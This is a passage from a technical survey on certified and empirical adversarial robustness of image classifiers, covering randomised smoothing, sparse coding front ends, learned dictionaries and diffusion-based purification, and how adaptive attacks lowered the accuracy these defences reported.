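Even AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for individual images. The defender adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Let p_A be the probability of that label under the noise and p_B the probability of the runner-up. No perturbation with a Euclidean (l2) length below

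$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the most common label, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The defender has to estimate the two probabilities from samples, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

If 99% of the noisy copies get one label and the other 1% all get another, the certified radius r is 2.33σ. With σ = 0.5, which is half the range from black to white, r is 1.16. The method works with any classifier, but the classifier must still recognise pictures under that much noise, so some defenders first remove the noise with a diffusion model.

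An l-infinity budget allows much longer perturbations. If every pixel moves by ε, the length is

$$\|e\|_2 = \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

At 8/255 this length is 1.7 for a CIFAR-10 image and 12 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. To certify those lengths with the same 99% vote, σ would have to be 0.75 for the small image and 5.2 for the large one, and noise five times the full brightness range would make the large image unrecognisable. The radius of 1.16 guarantees safety against pixel changes of about 5 brightness levels on the small image, but less than one level on the large image.

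A different noise distribution might seem the obvious remedy, since Gaussian noise suits l2 perturbations. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, proved that it can't help much. Let δ be the gap in score between the top label and the runner-up. Any noise η that guarantees l-infinity robustness for every possible base classifier must satisfy

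$$\mathbb{E}[\eta_i^2] = \Omega\left(N\varepsilon^2\,\frac{1-\delta}{\delta^2}\right)$$

for 99% of the pixels, where Ω means "at least a constant times". The typical noise in a pixel must therefore grow with ε√N, as it does in the Gaussian calculation. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) reached a similar conclusion for noise drawn independently for each pixel: no such distribution depends on the dimension in an essentially better way than the Gaussian.

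Neither result rules out every approach. The theorem of Blum and colleagues applies only to guarantees that hold for every base classifier, including one that adds up faint evidence from all N pixels. A classifier that is provably insensitive to most directions avoids this worst case, and a sparse transform is one way to build one.

### Certifying a few dimensions

Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, projected every image onto the same r-dimensional subspace before classifying it. When a transform keeps the K largest coefficients instead, the subspace changes with the image.

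The projection first improves the l2 certificate. Noise of standard deviation σ has a length of about σ√N in the full N-dimensional space but only about σ√r in the r-dimensional subspace. The defender can therefore use noise √(N/r) times as strong without obscuring the image more. For CIFAR-10, the projection kept 200 of the 1,024 dimensions in each colour channel, which would allow noise 2.26 times as strong, but about half that factor worked best in the experiments.

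At an l2 radius of 1.0, the earlier smoothing method certified 35% of CIFAR-10 images, with a clean accuracy of about 50%. Adding the projection raised clean accuracy to about 65% at the same certified accuracy. Some of this gain carries over to pixel budgets, since a radius of 1.0 covers every l-infinity perturbation up to 1/55.4, or 4.6 brightness levels. At very small radii, smoothing without the projection did better, because the projection discards some of the image.

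Awasthi and colleagues also tried to reduce the factor √N itself. A perturbation e reaches the classifier as Π(e), where Π is the projection, so what matters is the length of Π(e) rather than of e. The longest it can be, per unit of budget, is the infinity-to-2 norm:

$$\|\Pi\|_{\infty\to2} = \max_{\|e\|_\infty \le 1}\|\Pi(e)\|_2$$

The certified l-infinity budget is the certified l2 radius divided by the projection's l-infinity-to-l2 operator norm. This norm is √N with no projection and at least √r with a projection onto r dimensions.

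How low it gets depends on which patterns the projection keeps. Take any vector v of length 1 in the kept subspace, and let the attacker use e = sgn(v). A vector is at least as long as its dot product with any unit vector, so

$$\|\Pi(e)\|_2 \ \ge\ v \cdot \Pi(e) \ =\ \Pi(v)\cdot e \ =\ v \cdot \mathrm{sgn}(v) \ =\ \|v\|_1$$

The norm is therefore at least the l1 norm of every unit vector in the subspace. (It equals the largest of them, as choosing v along Π(e) shows.)

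The constant image, scaled to length 1, has N entries of 1/√N and an l1 norm of √N. Any projection that keeps an image's overall brightness therefore has a norm of √N, the same as using no filter. On the four-pixel strip, the filter that keeps the average and the left-right contrast has a norm of 2, so it doesn't improve on the unfiltered strip. A filter that kept only the contrast between the first two pixels would have a norm of 1.41, but it would be useless for most pictures.

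Deleting the average brightness barely helps, because the slowest cosine wave across the image has an l1 norm of about 0.90√N, so a projection that keeps it still has at least 90% of the full norm. Wide patterns are the problem here, as they were in the K/N theorems.

Awasthi and colleagues nevertheless report a norm of 30.22 on CIFAR-10, well below √3,072 = 55.4. They get this figure by limiting how much the attacker may change each cosine coefficient, rather than each pixel. The constant image has only one non-zero cosine coefficient, so the l1 norm of its coefficients is 1 and keeping it adds almost nothing to the reported norm.

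They then searched for subspaces made of vectors with few non-zero coefficients. Computing the norm exactly is intractable in general, so they designed a fast algorithm that returns a proven upper bound. The bounds for the three colour channels were 17.45, 17.51 and 17.39, not far above the minimum of √200 = 14.1. The square root of the sum of their squares is 30.22. The certified budget per coefficient is 1.83 times what the same l2 radius would give without the projection.

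That certificate guarantees little against an ordinary pixel attack. With a budget of 8/255 per pixel, an attacker can shift the flat coefficient of one colour channel by 32 × 8/255, or 1.0. An l2 radius of 1.0 certifies changes of only 1/30.22, or 0.033, per coefficient, about a thirtieth as much.

The argument for the new budget is that a large change to a single cosine coefficient puts a visible wave across the picture, even when each pixel changes only slightly. Awasthi and colleagues show examples on CIFAR-10 images, which are a fair reason to limit coefficients as well as pixels. Pixel attacks still matter, and the projection's contribution against them is the better l2 certificate, with the factor √N still in place.

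### A guarantee for sparse codes

A fixed projection is a crude form of sparsity because it keeps the same patterns for every image. Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora analysed a more flexible system in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* (2020). Its encoder describes each image x with a few columns of a matrix D, which training chooses, by solving

$$\hat z = \arg\min_z\ \tfrac12\|x - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

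A linear classifier then takes the weights ẑ as input. If the columns of D form an orthonormal basis, soft thresholding the coefficients at λ gives the solution, so the model includes wavelet shrinkage as a special case.

The guarantee depends on the encoder gap. In that special case, s coefficients are allowed to take any value, and the gap is the distance from the threshold λ down to the largest of the remaining coefficients. A perturbation of l2 length ν can move a coefficient by at most ν, so if the gap is at least ν, the remaining coefficients stay at zero and the attacker can affect only the chosen s. The predicted label is then safe if the classifier's margin is also large enough. For a general D, whose columns can overlap, the required gap is a constant times ν.

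This repairs a weakness in Marzi and colleagues' condition, which required the filter to keep exactly the same patterns under attack. Here a few coefficients near the threshold may cross it without abruptly changing the output. The researchers also avoid the demanding assumptions about how sparse signals generate the images that earlier guarantees relied on. They show that attacks of length ν add a term of order (1 + ν)²/m to the error bound for a system trained on m examples, a mild increase when ν is small.

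But the guarantee is for l2 perturbations, so applying it to a pixel budget reintroduces the factor √N. For a grey photograph of 224 by 224 pixels at 8/255, ν is 7.0. The gap must be at least ν and can't exceed λ, so λ must also be at least 7.0. In the illustrative photograph whose k-th largest coefficient is 250/k, only 35 of the 50,176 coefficients are that large. A version of the theorem stated for a pixel budget could use the smaller limit ε‖ψ‖₁ for narrow patterns, but wide patterns would still need nearly as large a gap.

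### When the perturbation is sparse instead

Sparsity is a more natural defence when the attacker changes a few pixels by any amount. Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas proposed a defence against this attack in 2018, based on a robust version of the sparse Fourier transform. A photograph can be described with few waves, but a change to a few pixels takes many waves to describe, so an algorithm can try to separate the two and keep the photograph's waves. They proved that the recovered coefficients stay close to the originals if the attacker changes few enough pixels.

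The proof covers the recovered image, not the classifier's label, and a small remaining error can still change the label. Tramèr and colleagues got past this defence and twelve others with adaptive attacks. The separation argument also fails for l-infinity perturbations, which can change every pixel at once and, like the photograph, can consist of a few low-frequency waves.

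## Learned dictionaries and diffusion denoisers in place of a fixed basis

Most of the filters so far use patterns chosen before looking at the images. Wavelets suit photographs in general, but patterns fitted to the data could describe each image with fewer coefficients, which would leave less room for an attacker's perturbation. Researchers have tried this with learned dictionaries and neural denoisers. Both resist l-infinity attacks better than fixed wavelets did, but neither has matched adversarial training.

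### A dictionary of small patches

Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks*, replaced the wavelets with a dictionary, a set of patterns that an algorithm fits to clean training images. Their front end cuts a CIFAR-10 image into 225 overlapping patches of 4 by 4 pixels, each holding 48 numbers. The dictionary has 500 unit-length patterns, about ten times as many as an orthonormal basis for a patch. The algorithm fits them so that a combination of a few can reproduce any training patch.

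For each patch, the front end computes the dot product c_l with every pattern d_l and keeps the 15 largest in size. It then reduces each of these to little more than its sign:

$$\bar c_l = \begin{cases} \mathrm{sgn}(c_l)\,\|d_l\|_1 & \text{if } |c_l| \ge 3\varepsilon\|d_l\|_1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold is three times the largest change an attacker can make to the coefficient. For a half-light, half-dark pattern and ε = 8/255, the two halves of the patch must differ by 48 brightness levels for the coefficient to pass.

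Soft thresholding passes an attacker's change to a large coefficient on to the classifier in full, but here the change has no effect unless it moves the coefficient across the threshold. The attacker can do this only for coefficients between two and four times ε‖d_l‖₁. The attacker can still push a coefficient out of the largest 15 by raising others above it.

A small convolutional network, the decoder, turns the surviving signs into an array the size of the image. Bakiskan and colleagues trained the decoder together with the classifier, on clean images only. The decoder's output doesn't have to look like the original image, as long as the classifier can label it.

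Large dictionaries can make sparse codes unstable. In *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions*, Seung (2022) found in experiments on MNIST that a slight change in an image can change its sparse code a great deal, and traced this to combinations of patterns that nearly cancel. For example, if two patterns are almost identical, a tiny change in the image can shift a lot of weight from one to the other. The front end avoids this problem by using plain dot products instead of solving for the best combination of weights.

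The next table compares the front end with two forms of adversarial training on the same 32-layer network. The last two columns limit the perturbation's Euclidean length to 0.6 and the sum of its pixel changes to 30.

| Defence on CIFAR-10 | No attack | l-infinity, 8/255 | l2, 0.6 | l1, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.66% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 79.41% | 43.27% | 52.09% | 19.98% |
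| TRADES, another form of adversarial training | 75.17% | 45.79% | 51.35% | 21.15% |
| Learned front end | 85.45% | 37.33% | 60.47% | 47.13% |

The learned front end is a big improvement on the wavelet front end, which was far less accurate on clean images and did about as well under attack only when the attack budget was a quarter as large. The learned front end also adds rounding and a decoder, so the improvement can't all be credited to the dictionary. Adversarial training still does better against l-infinity attacks, but it does worse against the other two kinds, which neither adversarially trained network was trained to resist.

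The 37% comes from a thorough attack by the defence's own designers. It used a smooth approximation of the threshold's slope, passed gradients through the 30 largest coefficients instead of 15, and ran 40 steps from each of 100 starting points. The number of starting points mattered most. A simpler version of the attack left 46.89% of images correctly labelled with ten starts and 38.43% with a hundred, while a single start with 1,000 steps left 57.13%. The wavelet front end on MNIST was similarly sensitive to restarts, so a better search would probably lower the 37%.

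An attack that estimates gradients by changing one pixel at a time succeeded on only 7% of the images tried. Bakiskan and colleagues don't count this as evidence of security, because changing a single pixel hardly affects the front end's output, so the attack can't estimate a useful gradient.

### Denoisers that choose a basis for each image

A dictionary gives every image the same list of patterns. A neural denoiser can go further, as Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, showed by taking trained denoisers apart. They used networks without additive constants, whose output is exactly the Jacobian multiplied by the input. The Jacobian is also nearly symmetric, so it has orthonormal eigenvectors e_k with eigenvalues λ_k, and the denoised version of a noisy image y is

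$$f(y) = \sum_k \lambda_k(y)\,\big(e_k(y)\cdot y\big)\,e_k(y)$$

This is shrinkage with factors λ_k. In wavelet shrinkage only the factors depend on the image, whereas here the patterns do too.

For a fixed basis and noise of standard deviation σ, the ideal factor for a clean coefficient θ_k is

$$\lambda_k = \frac{\theta_k^2}{\theta_k^2 + \sigma^2}$$

It is close to 1 when the coefficient is much larger than the noise and close to 0 when the coefficient is much smaller, so it is a gradual version of the oracle's choice to keep or delete.

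In a denoiser trained on 100,000 photographs of faces, the patterns were waves that run along the contours of the face and fill its smooth areas. The researchers then tried artificial pictures with smooth regions and smooth boundaries. In theory, the squared error for such pictures can fall at best as σ^(2α/(α+1)), where σ is the noise level and α measures the smoothness, and the networks came close to this rate. A tenfold drop in noise reduces the error tenfold when α = 1, which corresponds to wavelet coefficients that shrink as 1/k, and fortyfold when α = 4.

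The adaptation has limits. Five numbers describe a picture of a plain disc on a plain background, so an ideal denoiser would keep five patterns at low noise, but the trained network kept extra waves along the edge and in the background. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) also found support for wave-like bases in convolutional denoisers but not in transformers.

Against random noise, the average of the λ_k plays the same role as K/N did for the sparsifying front end, because the expected squared error of an ideal denoiser is σ² times their sum. But an attacker can choose directions where λ_k is close to 1, such as waves along the image's contours. The gradient through the denoiser is the classifier's gradient with its components multiplied by the same factors, so it is weighted towards those directions. Since the patterns depend on the input, the attacker can also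 change the basis as well as the coefficients.

### Purifying images with a generative model

Denoisers became popular as defences through generative models, which learn what realistic images look like. Purification uses such a model and is meant to move an attacked image back towards realistic ones. An early version, PixelDefend, used a model that predicts an image pixel by pixel. Its designers claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 9% with BPDA, and found that adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier did not improve on the classifier alone.

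Diffusion models produce much better images. A diffusion model is a denoiser trained at many noise levels, which generates pictures by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, turned this into a defence called DiffPure. It first adds noise to the attacked image x + e:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha}\,(x + e) + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;z$$

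Here z is standard Gaussian noise, brightness runs from −1 to 1, and α now sets the amount of noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The noise must be strong enough for this process to remove the perturbation, but not so strong that it erases the object.

For CIFAR-10, α is about 0.9, which gives noise with a strength of about 43 brightness levels, compared with an attacker's 8. This noise is still too weak to hide wide patterns, because it adds about 43 levels to every Haar coefficient, whereas the attacker can add 16 at level 1, 32 at level 2, 64 at level 3 and 256 at level 5, where one pattern covers the whole picture.

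Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distribution of attacked images closer to that of clean ones, but this doesn't show that any one image loses its perturbation. They also bounded the distance between the purified image and the clean one. The bound is the length of the perturbation plus two positive terms, so it can't guarantee that the purified image is closer to the clean one than the attacked image was.

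In 2022 tests, DiffPure labelled 70.64% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255, about five points more than the best comparable adversarially trained network. On ImageNet at 4/255, it labelled between 40.93% and 44.39% correctly, depending on the classifier.

### Better gradients, lower scores

Those results depended on how the attack computed its gradient. Storing every denoising step takes too much memory, so Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice it is affected by the numerical solver's errors.

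Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, took a simpler approach, computing the gradient through fewer, larger denoising steps that removed the same amount of noise but fit in memory. With PGD averaged over 20 random runs, this reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.84%, compared with 74.38% for the adjoint method and 81.45% for BPDA with the identity. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that BPDA does so badly here because a diffusion purifier makes structured changes even to clean images, whereas blurring and JPEG return nearly their input.

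Lee and Kim also tested a related defence, GDMP, which guides the denoising so that the output stays similar to the input. Under BPDA, the guidance made almost no difference. Under the better gradients, accuracy was 38.44% without guidance and 24.06% or 6.88% with it, depending on the similarity measure. This makes sense, since the guidance keeps the output close to the attacked image.

Purification also failed to help a classifier that was already robust, although Nie and colleagues had reported that it would. One adversarially trained network scored 69.03% on its own, 58.24% with a diffusion purifier and 52.97% with a purifier that added more noise. PixelDefend and the denoisers of Zhou and colleagues had the same problem.

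Much of the remaining robustness came from randomness. When Nie and colleagues denoised the images deterministically, accuracy under attack with the adjoint gradients was only 39.86%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave the attacker the random draws in advance and concluded that the purifiers have little ability to remove perturbations and mostly make it hard to find one that works for every draw.

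Randomness creates a different weakness, because an attacker can resubmit the same image until a random draw lets it through. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, pointed out that testing a single draw understates this risk. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, therefore measured both how often an attack caused at least one of ten purified copies to be mislabelled and how often it made the majority vote wrong. They also found errors in earlier gradient code. In some of it, rounding made the backward pass run the denoiser at slightly different noise levels from the forward pass.

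| Test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Gradient | An attack succeeds if | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint method | One purified copy is wrong | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Fewer, larger steps | One purified copy is wrong | 46.84% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | The majority of ten is wrong | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | Any of ten is wrong | 17.19% |

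Kassis and colleagues used a larger classifier than the other two, and only 256 images. On ImageNet at 4/255, with eight copies of each image, DiffPure scored either 29.69% or 32.81% by majority vote, depending on the classifier, and either 12.11% or 21.09% if one misclassified copy counted as a failure. The majority-vote figures are the best guide to what diffusion purification offers, since a sensible defender would take a vote. They are far below the 75.28% and 62.12% of the best adversarially trained models on RobustBench.

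The accuracy of a newer purifier, MimicDiffusion, fell further. It starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, and its designers reported 92.67% accuracy under attack. The gradient through that guidance needs second derivatives, which standard software leaves out by default, so the original attack had almost no usable gradient. With the correct gradient, accuracy by majority vote was 25.78%.

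Kassis and colleagues then replaced the pixel budget with a limit on a measure of visible difference. Their low-frequency attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to at most 3.13% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet, even with majority voting. *TARO* (2026) reports that the same kind of attack also reduced a recent version of DiffPure to 0%, but that its own purifier holds up better. Putting an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure didn't help, as accuracy under the attack was still only 0.78% on CIFAR-10. The attack isn't l-infinity bounded, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those for pixel budgets.

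These tests take a lot of computing time. In one experiment, *Keep It Real* (2025) could attack only 16 images a day on a high-end graphics processor. This tempts researchers to stop attacks early, which makes the defence look stronger than it is. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which tests purifiers on web pages shown to AI agents, checked for this by running its exact-gradient attack for longer on 20 pages. The longer attack lowered one purifier's accuracy by a further 2.5 points and another's by a further 15.

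### Purifiers that treat frequencies differently

Some recent purifiers are again based on the idea that perturbations are mostly fine detail. At each denoising step, FreqPure, the method in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, copies the strength of the low frequencies from the attacked image and keeps their phase (the position of each wave) close to that image's. The diffusion model supplies the high frequencies. This preserves the picture's broad structure, along with much of any low-frequency perturbation. The paper tests FreqPure against PGD, using Lee and Kim's approximate gradients.

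MANI-Pure, by Huang and colleagues, adds a step before FreqPure that is meant to direct more noise at the weaker frequencies. It computes a weight for each frequency band, converts the weights into a map over the pixels and multiplies independent noise by that map. But this only changes how strong the noise is at each location. Its expected energy is still the same at every frequency, so the step doesn't target particular frequencies.

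MANI-Pure reports accuracy of 91.02% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 67.30% on ImageNet at 4/255, using a large CLIP model as the classifier. The attacker knew the defence and ran PGD for ten steps, averaging each gradient over ten random draws. Lee and Kim's CIFAR-10 attack used 200 steps and 20 draws.

Two results suggest that the shorter attack was too weak. It left DiffPure with 85.55% accuracy, one point below its clean accuracy in the same test, whereas Lee and Kim had measured 46.84% with a different classifier. BPDA also did more damage to MANI-Pure on CIFAR-10 than PGD did, leaving 88.67%, although an approximate gradient shouldn't beat an accurate one. Until someone runs a longer attack with exact gradients, the 91% is weak evidence of robustness.

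### A guarantee from noise and a denoiser

Randomised smoothing can also give a provable guarantee for a denoiser followed by a classifier. Its certificate holds for any classifier, including this combination, so it stays valid however badly the denoiser performs. A poor denoiser makes the vote over noisy copies less decisive, which shrinks the certified radius.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, built such a system from a diffusion model and a classifier that already existed. To apply smoothing noise of standard deviation σ, they choose the diffusion model's noise level so that

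$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

They then denoise each copy in a single step. This is faster than DiffPure's gradual denoising, and the classifier was also more accurate on the resulting images. Carlini and colleagues suggest that gradual denoising loses information because every step adds fresh noise and the model replaces the lost detail with invented detail.

On ImageNet, the system certified 71.1% of images against perturbations with an l2 length of up to 0.5, 14 percentage points more than any earlier method. Spread evenly over an image's 150,528 values, a perturbation of that length changes each value by only a third of a brightness level. On CIFAR-10's smaller images, the same length allows a change of 2.3 levels per value, and a version of the system with a fine-tuned classifier certified 65.5% of images at that length.

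The CIFAR-10 figure compares well with the wavelet front end, which scored 39.60% against one attack at 2 levels. The certified system uses a much larger classifier trained on far more data, so the comparison isn't a fair test of the two filters. The certified result does show that a denoiser can contribute to a guarantee at small pixel budgets. Each CIFAR-10 certificate requires 100,000 noisy copies of the image, and each ImageNet certificate requires 10,000.

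### When the perturbation comes first

In the cases so far, the defender fixes the filter and the attacker then responds. The order is reversed when artists and photographers try to stop generative models from learning to imitate or edit their work. They can publish each picture with a small added perturbation designed to disrupt such models, and anyone who wants to use the picture anyway can then choose a filter to remove the perturbation.

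Recent studies find that purification, including purification with diffusion models, often removes perturbations that a publisher has added to a picture. The publisher can design the perturbation to survive every filter known at the time, but can't change copies that have already been downloaded. Someone who copies the picture can try one filter after another, or wait for a better one. A purifier that fails against an attacker who has studied it can therefore still work well against a perturbation fixed years earlier.
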